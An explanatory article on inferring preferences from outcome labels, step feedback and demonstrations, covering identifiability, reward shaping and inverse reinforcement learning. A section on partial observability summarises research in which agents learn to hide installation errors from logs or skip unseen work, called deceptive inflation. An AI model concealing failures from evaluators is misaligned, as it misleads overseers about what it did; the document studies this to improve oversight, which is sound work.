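# Inferring Preferences from Final Results and from Individual Steps

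## Deciding what the inferred preferences must be good for

Reward learning means inferring what a person wants from evidence they supply and expressing it in numbers that a machine can maximise. Researchers use it for tasks where nobody can write those numbers down directly. Many such tasks take several steps, which makes the inference harder. Someone who is pleased with a finished report may have valued the careful reading behind it, or may have cared only about the report. Labels on finished results and evidence about individual steps both reveal preferences, but each leaves some of them uncertain. How much harm that uncertainty does depends on what the inferred preferences are for.

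Suppose an assistant answers a research question in two steps. It first checks its sources or skips the check, and then writes a short or long answer. The second choice starts from the same situation either way, so the value of a short answer does not depend on whether the assistant checked its sources.

A reward is a number for how much the person values a single step. Let the person's true rewards be 4 for checking, 0 for skipping the check, 3 for a short answer and 1 for a long one. A trajectory is the ordered record of every situation and action in one attempt at the task, and the example allows four. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, which is 7 for a check and a short answer, 5 for a check and a long answer, 3 for no check and a short answer, and 1 for no check and a long answer. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it may leave part of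 the choice to chance ("check half the time"). The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which here is to always check and always write a short answer.

Many authors give later rewards less weight, multiplying by a discount factor γ below 1 at each step. The example uses a plain sum. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) does too, for tasks that run for a fixed number of steps.

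### Kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback is one label for a whole trajectory. In Jia and colleagues' format, the learner sees the full trajectory and a single total, so an entry might read "checked, wrote short: 7". Step feedback gives a number for every step, as in "checked: 4, wrote short: 3". Comparisons between two whole trajectories also count as outcome feedback because they concern only the totals.

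Pass-or-fail labels can omit some of a person's preferences. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, distinguishes a binary success label from a return because the label records only whether the agent completed the task. Suppose the person passes any attempt worth 5 or more. Then both attempts with a check pass and both without one fail, so the labels contain no information about the preference for short answers.

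Evidence about steps comes in two kinds. A person may do the task herself while the learner watches which of the available actions she chooses at each moment. She doesn't assign rewards to her actions, so the learner has to assume something about how actions relate to rewards, for instance that people usually take the better option. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Alternatively, the person may judge each step that someone else took, such as by saying that a check was worthwhile or that an answer ran too long. These judgments can cover steps that she would never have taken herself.

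A process reward model scores each step of a trajectory, and an outcome reward model scores only the whole trajectory. As Jia and colleagues point out, neither has to be trained on the matching kind of data. For example, someone can fit step scores to data that contains only trajectory totals, but those scores may not be meaningful.

### Noisy comparisons

People who compare two trajectories sometimes pick the worse one. The usual description of such slips is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option rises with its lead in return. With returns G₁ and G₂ it reads

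P(first preferred) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where β is the judge's sensitivity. Take the attempts worth 7 and 3, which differ only in the check, and a sensitivity of 0.5. The lead is 4, half of that is 2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) comes to 0.88, so the judge prefers the checked answer 88% of the time. At a sensitivity of 0.1 the figure drops to 60%. Two attempts with equal returns split the judge's votes evenly at any sensitivity.

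The formula uses only the gap between the returns, so adding 10 to every return changes no prediction. It multiplies that gap by β, so a learner who does not know β cannot tell a careless judge with strong preferences from a careful judge with weak ones. For example, returns of 14 and 6 with β = 0.25 give 88% again.

A judge's mistakes help reveal how much better one option is than another. A judge who never erred would choose an option worth 7 over one worth 3 every time, and over one worth 6.9 every time, so the data would not show the size of the difference. With Bradley-Terry noise, the rate of disagreement reveals it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) stress this point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, but they also warn that it depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise and on unlimited data. Real judges may well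 err in some other pattern.

### What unlimited data leave open

A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it uniquely. Usually the data would only narrow it down to a known set of alternatives, which makes the reward partially identifiable. Skalse and colleagues formalize this by treating a data source as a function f that maps a reward to the unlimited supply of data it would produce. Two rewards belong to the same group if f returns the same data for both. A learner can identify the right group from this data, but not which reward in the group is the true one.

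They treat the intended use in the same way, as a function g that takes a reward and returns, for example, the best policy. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if every reward in a group serves it equally well, that is, if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂). Cleverer processing cannot remove this requirement. If a learner first reduces the data to an intermediate quantity, whatever that quantity leaves undetermined stays undetermined in everything computed from it.

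Even if the learner in the example is given all four returns exactly, it cannot determine the four unknown rewards. Each return gives one equation, but the returns satisfy 7 + 1 = 5 + 3, so the fourth equation follows from the other three, and one number remains free. For example, adding 2 to both first-step rewards and subtracting 2 from both second-step rewards leaves every return the same. The table shows the true reward, this shifted version, and a third reward used below.

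| | Check | Skip | Short | Long | Check, short | Check, long | Skip, short | Skip, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Shifted reward | 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Lopsided reward | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The shift is a case of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Potential shaping assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to a next situation s′. In the example, γ is 1, and the potential is 0 at the start, 2 after the first step and 0 at the end, so the first step gains 2 and the second loses 2. On a longer trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are summed, leaving only the potentials at the start and end. A non-zero potential at the start would change every return from that start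 by the same amount, so comparing those returns could not reveal it.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses shaping to give an agent step rewards alongside its final one, states that the final potential must be zero and that the shaping must use the same discount as the return. If having written a long answer carries a potential of 5, an attempt with a long answer gains 5 that no later step takes back. The attempt with a check and a long answer then rises from 5 to 10, above the attempt that is truly best.

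Engineers shape rewards on purpose within those conditions. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) turns a language model's feedback into potentials, which steer an agent's exploration without changing the set of best policies, even when the feedback is poor. This protects training from bad feedback, but it also means we cannot tell from the best policy whether the rewards for individual steps are right.

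### Four uses for an inferred reward

Whoever chooses the feedback should first decide what the inferred reward will be used for. It may be used to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from, to rank all the policies available there, to guide action in a changed environment, or to explain which steps the person valued. A reward known exactly would serve all four purposes, but the usual data don't identify it exactly, and a reward that is adequate for one purpose can be useless for another.

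Finding the best policy in the same environment requires the least of the inferred preferences. The fitted reward only has to rank the right action highest in each situation, which in the example means ranking checking above skipping and short above long. The lopsided reward in the table does both, so an assistant that maximises it behaves perfectly, even though it gives brevity five times the weight of checking and the person gives brevity half the weight of checking.

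Skalse and colleagues describe every way to change the rewards without changing the best policy. Each situation can be given any new value. The rewards must then be set so that, for each best action, the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation equals the value of the current one. For every other action, this sum must be smaller, by any amount. If the values are 10 at the start, 6 in the middle and 0 at the end, checking must earn 4 and a short answer 6, while skipping can earn anything below 4 and a long answer anything below 6, even minus 1,000.

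This tolerance depends on the learner reaching the best policy. Training methods often stop short of it, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. A person may also have to choose between two finished assistants, neither ideal. Suppose one always checks but writes at length, and the other is brief but never checks. The true reward gives the first 5 and the second 3, but the lopsided reward gives them 1 and 5, so a person relying on it would choose the wrong assistant.

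Ranking all policies correctly requires more of a fitted reward than identifying the best one. If a policy checks with probability p and writes short with probability q, its expected return under the true reward is 1 + 4p + 2q. A fitted reward ranks every policy correctly only if it makes checking matter exactly twice as much as brevity. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when one can be turned into the other through potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and S′-redistribution, which shifts reward among the possible results of an action while keeping that action's average reward the same. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, there are always rewards that agree on the best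 policies but disagree on the ranking, unless the task consists of one situation with two actions.

Comparing the numerical values of a fitted reward and a known one can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the values greatly without affecting the ranking of policies, and if the rewards are very close to zero, flipping their signs reverses the ranking with almost no change in the values. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose distances that avoid both problems. Their method removes shaping and redistribution, divides each reward by the size of what remains, and then measures the distance between the two. The distance is zero exactly when the rankings agree, and a small distance limits how much one can lose by relying on the wrong reward. They are also rightly sceptical of testing a reward on held-out data, because a policy that maximises the reward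 will produce trajectories that the test data did not contain.

A changed environment introduces options or probabilities that the data never covered. Suppose a new house rule forbids short answers but lets the assistant hand in its notes with no written answer, which the person values at 0. Under the true reward, a check followed by a long answer earns 5 and a check followed by bare notes earns 4, so the assistant should write the long answer. Under the shifted reward, the totals are 5 and 6, so the assistant hands in its notes. The two rewards were equally good in the old task. Shaping would have stayed harmless if it had also subtracted 2 from the new option, but the learner cannot infer that amount from the old data, which contain nothing about the option. The data show how a short answer compares with a long one but not how either compares with writing nothing, so the learner lacks a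 zero point.

Changed odds cause a different failure, which mostly affects learners that only watch a person's actions. For example, one person may value checking sources at 4 whatever the check finds, while another values it at 6 if the sources hold up and −4 if they don't. In a field where 80% of sources hold up, a check is worth 4 on average to both people, so they behave identically. In a field where only 30% hold up, the average for the second person is −1, so she should skip the check, while the first should still do it. Watching them in the first field, for however long, would not reveal this difference. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper proves that even small changes in the odds can void the guarantee for the standard models of how people act.

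When the group of candidate rewards is too wide for the intended use, it is still possible to measure the potential loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how far performance in that use can drop because the data do not single out one reward, then choose whatever performs best under the worst-case candidate. If the true and the shifted reward were the only candidates under the new house rule, either decision would lose at most 1 point, which many people could accept. If shifts of any size are allowed, the possible loss has no limit.

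Explaining which steps the person valued is a different task because it doesn't produce a policy. Skalse and Abate made this distinction in their 2022 paper. For imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward matches the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as it helps the imitation, but for understanding a person, that match is the goal. The true and shifted rewards produce the same behaviour, but in one the person mildly likes long answers (1) and in the other she dislikes them (−1). Exact returns cannot decide between the two, so they don't support an explanation in terms of likes and dislikes. They do support one in terms of differences, such as that checking matters twice as much to her as brevity, because the gaps of 4 and 2 are the same in both rows.

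Even the differences are reliable only because the example is so simple. If the second situation included a record of whether a check took place, as it would in most real tasks, a potential could treat the two cases differently. With a potential of −4 for the checked situation, checking earns 0, the same as skipping, while a short answer earns 7 after a check and 3 without one, and a long answer earns 5 or 1. All four returns are unchanged. But the original rewards imply that the person values checking itself, whereas the new ones imply that she values answers more when they follow a check and places no value on the check alone. If the assistant checked its sources and then wrote nothing, it would earn 4 under the original rewards and 0 under the new ones.

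## Fitting a reward to final results

A learner can fit a reward to every step even when a judge labels only whole trajectories. It looks for step rewards whose sum along each trajectory reproduces the judge's label.

### Two objectives

For scores, Jia and colleagues use least squares. Let τᵢ be the i-th trajectory, Rᵢ its score, and r(τᵢ) the sum of the rewards that a candidate reward r assigns to its steps. The learner picks the r that minimises

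Σᵢ (r(τᵢ) − Rᵢ)²

Suppose the judge in the running example scores the four attempts 7, 5, 3 and 2, where the last score is 1 too high. No step rewards add up to these scores exactly, because that would require 7 + 2 to equal 5 + 3. The best fit has returns of 6.75, 5.25, 3.25 and 1.75, each 0.25 away from the judge's score. In this fit, the reward for checking is 3.5 higher than for skipping, and the reward for a short answer is 1.5 higher than for a long one. The true differences are 4 and 2.

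Scoring the same attempts again shows whether the misfit came from a scoring mistake. If the average score for the fourth attempt settles at 1, the fit recovers the gaps of 4 and 2. If it settles at 2, the judge values a check more before a short answer (4) than before a long one (3). Step rewards can express that preference only if the second situation includes a record of whether a check took place.

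Jia and colleagues use a fitted reward to turn trajectories scored on their final results into data with a reward for each step. They split the trajectories in half, fit step rewards to one half, and label each step in the other half with a fitted reward. Any training method that requires step rewards can then use the labeled half as if somebody had judged each step. The same conversion works for comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

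The usual objective for comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2017, is maximum likelihood. If the judge preferred τᵢ⁺ to τᵢ⁻ in the i-th comparison, the learner minimises

−Σᵢ log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(τᵢ⁺) − r(τᵢ⁻)))) ]

The term in square brackets is the probability that the candidate reward assigns to the choice the judge made. With β = 0.5 and a fitted gap of 4, each choice of the better attempt adds 0.13 to the total, and each choice of the worse one adds 2.13. The fit therefore widens a gap until widening it further would add more to the total from the judge's mistakes than it would subtract from her other choices. If she prefers the checked answer in 88 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is log(0.88 / 0.12) / 0.5, or about 4.

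If a judge prefers one result to another in ten comparisons out of ten, no finite gap between their rewards fits best, because a wider gap always makes ten wins more likely. Engineers usually prevent this by penalising large rewards. The size of the fitted gap then depends on the penalty as well as on the judge, so a small set of unanimous comparisons is poor evidence of how strong her preference is.

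### What unlimited labels fix

With exact scores for every trajectory that can occur, the learner knows every return. Skalse and colleagues prove that these returns determine the reward function except for potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and the rewards for steps that no trajectory can reach, which may take any value.

The proof shows why two rewards that give every full trajectory the same return can differ only through a potential. From any situation that an attempt can reach, one fixed opening can be joined to each possible continuation to form a full trajectory. The two rewards have the same total on each of these trajectories, so any difference between them over the opening must be cancelled over the continuation. The opening is fixed, so the difference over the continuation is the same for every continuation. It therefore depends only on the situation, which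 makes it a potential. In the running example, the shifted reward is 2 higher than the true reward for a check and 2 lower for either kind of answer.

Other kinds of label determine less about the returns. The table shows what each kind determines when the learner has unlimited labels, and gives a set of returns that the learner could not distinguish from the true returns of 7, 5, 3 and 1. A lottery here is a gamble with stated odds over whole trajectories.

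| Labels | What they fix | Returns that would produce the same labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Every return | 7, 5, 3, 1 only |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons with known β | Every gap between returns | 17, 15, 13, 11 |
| Error-free choices between lotteries | The ratios between the gaps | 24, 20, 16, 12 |
| Error-free ranking of trajectories | The order | 8.9, 5, 4.9, 1 |

For the last row, Skalse and colleagues prove only that a ranking leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as choices between lotteries do, and more in some tasks. They do not determine the exact extent of that ambiguity.

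The constant that comparisons leave undetermined is the same for every starting situation only because the result assumes that the judge also compares attempts that started differently. If the judge only compares answers to the same question, each question has its own undetermined constant. This is harmless when the assistant must answer whatever it receives, but it would matter if the assistant could choose which question to answer.

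Scores, Bradley-Terry comparisons and lottery choices all determine how every policy ranks in the environment where the data came from, but a ranking of trajectories does not. For example, suppose one assistant always checks and writes at length, while another checks half the time and always writes briefly. Both have an expected return of 5 under the true reward, but the returns in the last row of the table give them 5 and 6.9.

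Labels on whole trajectories can also reveal differences in preferences that don't show in behavior. The two people described earlier behave identically, although one values every check at 4 and the other values it at 6 or −4, depending on what it finds. After a check and a short answer, the first person always gives a score of 7, while the second gives 9 if the sources held up and −1 if they did not. A reward fitted to those scores remains valid when the chance that the sources hold up changes, provided that the same trajectories remain possible.

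### Strength of preference

Suppose an assistant can hand in a decent report now or try a risky method that produces an excellent report half the time and a worthless one otherwise. One person values the worthless, decent and excellent reports at 0, 6 and 10, and another values them at 0, 4 and 10. The risky method is worth 5 on average to each of them, so the assistant should hand in the decent report for the first person and take the risk for the second. Because both people rank the reports in the same order, no number of error-free comparisons between reports would show which person the assistant is working for.

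Bradley-Terry errors would let the learner tell the two people apart. With β = 0.5, the first person prefers the decent report to the worthless one 95% of the time and the excellent report to the decent one 88% of the time. For the second person, the two percentages are swapped. The learner can choose between the report and the gamble without knowing β, because it needs only the ratio of the gaps. The log odds of preferring one report to another are β times the gap between them, so dividing one log odds by the other cancels β and leaves that ratio.

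This works only because the learner has the right model of how errors depend on the gap. If a judge picks the worse report 10% of the time however far apart the two are, her error rates contain no information about strength of preference, but a learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model will still infer it from them. The decent report beats the worthless one as often as the excellent report beats the decent one, so the learner places the decent report exactly halfway, at 5. It therefore rates the gamble and the decent report as equally good, which is wrong for both people.

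A learner can test for this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the decent report beats the worthless one and the excellent report beats the decent one, each at 9 to 1, the excellent report should beat the worthless one at 81 to 1, or nearly 99% of the time. The judge with the constant error rate would prefer the excellent report only 90% of the time. Anyone fitting comparisons should check a few such chains before relying on the sizes of the fitted gaps.

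Lotteries can reveal how strongly a person prefers one result to another even if she makes no errors in choosing. She chooses between the decent report for certain and a gamble that gives her the excellent one with probability p and the worthless one otherwise. The learner adjusts p until she is indifferent. If that happens at 60%, the decent report's value lies 60% of the way from the worthless report's to the excellent one's. The method goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on utility in the 1940s. It assumes that she weighs a gamble by its expected return, so if she dislikes risk for its own sake, the learner will overestimate how much she values the decent report.

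### When the data miss a combination

Even unlimited labels don't help if they all concern the same few trajectories. Suppose a new person with different tastes has seen the work of two assistants. She gave a 7 to the one that always checked its sources and wrote at length, and a 3 to the one that never checked and wrote briefly. She has never seen work from an assistant that checks its sources and writes briefly, or from one that writes at length without checking.

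Let c be the amount that checking adds and l the amount that length adds. The scores tell the learner only that c + l = 4. Here are two rewards that fit them perfectly:

| | c | l | Check, long (seen) | Skip, short (seen) | Check, short (unseen) | Skip, long (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only checking matters | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Checking is a cost | −2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

If only checking matters, the assistant should check, and the length of the answer makes no difference. But if checking lowers the reward, the best attempt is a long answer without a check, which nobody has tried. Even a million more scores for the same two kinds of attempt would not show which reward is correct, and neither would a test on held-out data from the same assistants, because both rewards predict those scores without error.

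A fitting program will still return a single answer. If it penalizes large rewards, as many do, it will set c and l to 2 each. Those numbers result from how the program breaks ties, and 4 and 0 would fit the person's scores just as well.

The example is consistent with the proof by Jia and colleagues that fitting totals works when the data cover every step a new policy would take, even if they do not cover its whole trajectories. Each of the four steps here appears in half of the data, but the proof also assumes that a single policy collected the data and chose each action by looking only at the current situation. Pooling the work of two assistants with fixed habits breaks that assumption. If a single policy of this kind sometimes skipped the check and sometimes wrote at length, it would occasionally do both in one attempt. If the second situation included whether a check took place, "write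 at length after skipping" would be a separate step, and the data would not cover it.

The learner can test for this problem before it trains anything. The difference in return between two policies depends on how often each policy takes each step. The data determine that difference if the difference in the policies' step counts is a weighted sum of the differences in step counts between labelled trajectories. In the example, the only labelled difference is "add a check and make the answer long". No multiple of it gives "add a check and leave the length alone", so the data do not determine the value of a check.

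This test is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants the best policy. For that, it is enough that the same policy is best under every reward that fits the data. The learner can check its preferred policy by searching those rewards for one under which another policy does better. Suppose it knows that c and l both lie between −6 and 6. Then c lies between −2 and 6. Checking and writing at length always earns 7, and no alternative can earn more than 9, so it can fall short by at most 2. Skipping the check and writing at length could fall short by 8. Without further labels, the cautious choice is to keep checking and writing at length.

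If the learner can collect more labels, it should ask about a pair for which the rewards that still fit the data predict different preferences. Comparing the same two attempts again would not distinguish the two rewards in the table, since both predict 88% at β = 0.5. Comparing "check, long" with "skip, long" would, because she would prefer the checked answer 88% of the time if only checking matters, but 27% of the time if checking lowers the reward.

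If repeated answers favour the unchecked version, c is negative, l must be above 4, and the best policy is settled. If they favour the checked version, the learner still has to ask whether she prefers checked answers to be long or short. A score would be quicker than either comparison, since one accurate score for "skip, long" determines both c and l. Someone also has to produce the missing attempt, for example by instructing an assistant to skip the check and write a long answer.

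In large tasks, nobody can list all the surviving rewards. A common substitute is to fit several reward models to the same data and ask about the pairs where their predictions differ most. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all break ties the same way. In the example, several programs that break ties toward small rewards would all return 2 and 2.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

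So far, the judge has seen everything the assistant did. In practice she may see only a log, a video or the finished answer. If she sees only the answer to a sum, she cannot tell whether the working was sound or a mistake happened to produce the right answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had a grip and gave it good marks.

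Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what a learner infers from such feedback. In their model, the evaluator sees an observation o and forms a belief B(τ | o) about which trajectory produced it. She then judges by the return she expects:

G_B(o) = Σ_τ B(τ | o) G(τ)

Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with G_B in place of the true return G. A standard fit doesn't account for this and treats her choices as judgments of what the assistant actually did, so the fitted reward measures how good each trajectory looks to her.

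Suppose the evaluator in the running example reads only the answers and thinks that the assistant checks its sources half the time. She then values a short answer at 5, halfway between 7 and 3, and a long one at 3. The standard fit assigns a value of 2 to brevity and 0 to checking. An assistant trained on that reward gains nothing by checking, and it will stop if checking has any downside for it.

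Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy, normally the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy looks better than the reference and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average. In overjustification, she underestimates it by less on average than the reference, but it earns a lower true return, for instance because it spends effort proving that it did the work. They prove that if the trajectory fully determines the observation, a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show at least one of these failures.

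Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing both has a reward of 11, and stopping after the driver has a reward of 1. If the agent installs the driver but fails to install CUDA, the reward is −4 if the error is visible and −5 if the agent hides it. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure. If she thinks the probability that it hid one is p, she expects a reward of 1 − 6p. This is higher than −4 whenever p is below 5/6, so even an evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure will train it to hide its errors.

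In their other example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then try to add NumPy, a library for it. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so it looks the same as no attempt, while a failure is always visible. The agent can prove its success with a long log, which the evaluator dislikes. In one case, the installation works half the time, and a quiet success is worth 6, a success with the long log 5, no attempt 1 and a failure 0. Trying quietly is the best policy, with an expected return of 3, but the standard fit never chooses it, because not trying looks better to the evaluator: it produces the same silence without the risk of a visible failure. If she thinks a silent log means success less than 30% of the time, the standard fit favours the long log, which is overjustification. If she thinks it means success more often than that, the fit favours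 not trying.

If the learner knows what the evaluator believes on seeing each observation, it can include G_B in the maximum-likelihood objective and treat her verdicts as judgments of what she thought had happened. This removes the mistake in the fit, but some ambiguity may remain. Lang and colleagues prove that her choices determine the returns up to a constant and up to any change that meets two conditions: some set of step rewards could produce it, and it averages to zero under her beliefs for every observation. In the running example, subtracting 4 from the reward for checking and adding 4 to the reward for skipping meets both conditions. Every answer looks exactly as good to her as before, but skipping is now the better choice.

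Showing her one attempt in full would remove the ambiguity here. Suppose she sees the log of a checked attempt with a short answer. She judges it to be worth 7, which is 2 more than the same answer without a log. The log raised her confidence in the check from 50% to 100%, so 2 is half the value of a check, and a check is worth 4. This calculation depends on knowing her belief. If she had actually thought that the assistant checks 60% of the time, the log would have added only 1.6, and a learner that assumed 50% would have put the value of a check at 3.2. That estimate is too low but still positive, so the assistant would still check. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

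Lang and colleagues also compared the two fits on four versions of the installation tasks, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. The standard fit led to a wrong policy in all four, and the fit that modelled the evaluator's view led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, a CUDA task, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases, and a fitted reward can still be enormous for success with suppressed errors. The theory predicts the same kind of ambiguity in the other CUDA task, and they attribute the good result there to luck.

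Only the two NumPy successes are therefore good evidence for the method. In those cases, other logs contain enough information about the individual steps to determine the value of stopping after Python. The learner can then work out the value of a quiet success from how good a silent log looks to her. Where ambiguity remains, modelling her view can lead to worse policies than the standard fit does. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some of the rewards that fit her choices have this effect.

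Real evaluators do not hold a probability for every possible trajectory, which limits where this applies. Lang and Forré replace those probabilities with beliefs about features, such as how thoroughly the assistant checked its sources. The return becomes a sum of feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator likes that feature. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about different observations. An evaluator who always thinks a check is 50% likely fails this condition, since no mixture of her beliefs describes an attempt that certainly included one.

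The learner can also use a richer model instead of her exact list of features, as long as that model leaves no ambiguity and can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that her own beliefs allow. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but they have not tested this.

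## Reading a reward from a person's actions

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches a person do the task herself and infers which rewards would make her actions sensible. With enough observation, the learner can work out her policy by counting how often she takes each action in each situation. The reward it infers from that policy depends on how it assumes she chooses actions based on what she wants.

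Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that she acts optimally and described every reward under which her policy is the best one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for rewards attached to situations. For every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each situation. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between situations under the person's own policy and under action a. Her expected return from each situation is (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The inequality holds if she could never do better by switching to a for one step.

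A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because the left side is then zero. If a person gains nothing from any action, any behaviour is optimal for her. Amin and Singh point out that zero still fits however many environments she acts in, so the learner has to assume that she wants something.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which a person's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Suppose the person in the running example always checks her sources and always writes a short answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and 5, the widest margins come from giving 5 to checking and to short answers, and 0 to skipping and to long ones. An assistant that maximises this reward behaves perfectly, but both gaps are 5 because of the limits on the reward, while her true gaps are 4 and 2.

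### If she always acts optimally

Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal person's policy determines only which actions are best in each situation. This is enough for an assistant that will work in the same environment. But the policy identifies all the best actions only if the person varies her choice among equally good ones. If she always picks the same one, the learner cannot tell whether the others are equally good or worse.

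Recordings of her work narrow down her reward less than her full policy would, because they cover only the situations she reaches. Suppose the second situation includes a record of whether a check took place. She always checks, so nobody sees what she would write after skipping. A long answer there could be worth −100 to her, or 6, since skipping the check and then getting 6 is still worse than the 7 she gets now. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards in situations a person never reaches can take almost any value, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to go there. If the source database is down one day and the assistant has to skip the check, it can't tell from her past behaviour how long the answer should be.

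### If she errs in a known way

A person who sometimes takes the worse action reveals more. The Q-value of an action is the return she can expect after taking it and then following a given policy, here the best one. Its advantage A(s, a) is that Q-value minus the value of following the policy from the start. In the standard model of noisy behaviour, she takes action a in situation s with probability

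π(a | s) = exp(βA(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βA(s, b))

where b runs over all the available actions. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to single actions instead of whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a close relative as the most popular version of the method at that time. In that version, she maximises her return plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Skalse and colleagues prove that both models leave the same ambiguity.

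If she checks her sources 88% of the time, the log odds are about 2. They equal β times the difference in advantage between checking and skipping, so that difference is about 4 if β is 0.5 and about 2 if β is 1. As with comparisons of whole attempts, one frequency isn't enough to separate β from the difference in advantage, but a second frequency gives the ratio between the two differences. If she writes a short answer 73% of the time, the log odds for that choice are about 1, so checking matters about twice as much to her as brevity. This assumes that she takes equal care over both choices. If she rushes the writing, the learner will underestimate how much she values brevity.

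When the learner does know β, Skalse and colleagues prove that her choices determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution among the possible next situations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit when a reward depends only on the situation and the action:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

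Here v(s) is the value she places on being in situation s, and E averages over the next situation s′. Any choice of v produces a reward that explains her behaviour, so one number remains free for each situation. The running example has four unknown rewards and two independent frequencies, which leaves two free numbers, whereas exact scores for whole trajectories left only one. The extra free number is a constant that can be added to every return, because her choices show which option is better but not how good either is.

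Since v is free, the learner cannot separate what she values now from what she expects later. If the second situation records the check, a frequency of 88% fits both someone who values checking itself at 4 points and someone who places no value on checking itself but values answers 4 points more when they follow a check. Exact returns leave the same ambiguity. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods tacitly treat v as constant, as if the person looked no further than the next step. A learner using such a method would credit the check itself with 4 points in both cases.

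Inferring a reward from a person's actions also requires the right kind of noise in her choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two actions worth 0 and 2 and a person with a sensitivity of 1. Under the standard model, she takes the better action 88% of the time. When they replace that model's bonus for varied choices with a penalty on the squared probabilities, she takes the better action every time. She would do the same for any gap of 1 or more between the two values, so her behaviour no longer shows how large the gap is.

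### Aims or competence

People also err systematically. For example, the person might value a check at 4 and make one 88% of the time when she thinks of it, but forget half the time. She then checks in 44% of tasks. A learner that assumes the standard model with β = 0.5 treats forgotten checks as choices not to check. It will conclude that a check is worth about −0.5 to her, so the assistant it trains will never check.

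Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never rule out this kind of mistake. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

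Their most troubling case reverses both the planner and the reward. The negative of a planner treats every reward as if its sign were flipped, so giving it the negative reward cancels the two reversals. In the 88% example, β = 0.5 with a gap of 4 and β = −0.5 with a gap of −4 both give log odds of 2. The first pair of values describes a person who likes checking and usually does what she likes, while the second describes a person who hates checking and usually does what she hates. The two act alike in every environment, so further observation can't distinguish them.

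The second person is about as simple an explanation as the original, so it can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program. Some useless explanations are among the simplest of all, such as a person who gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. These results hold for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these, since it has to specify every human bias and its strength.

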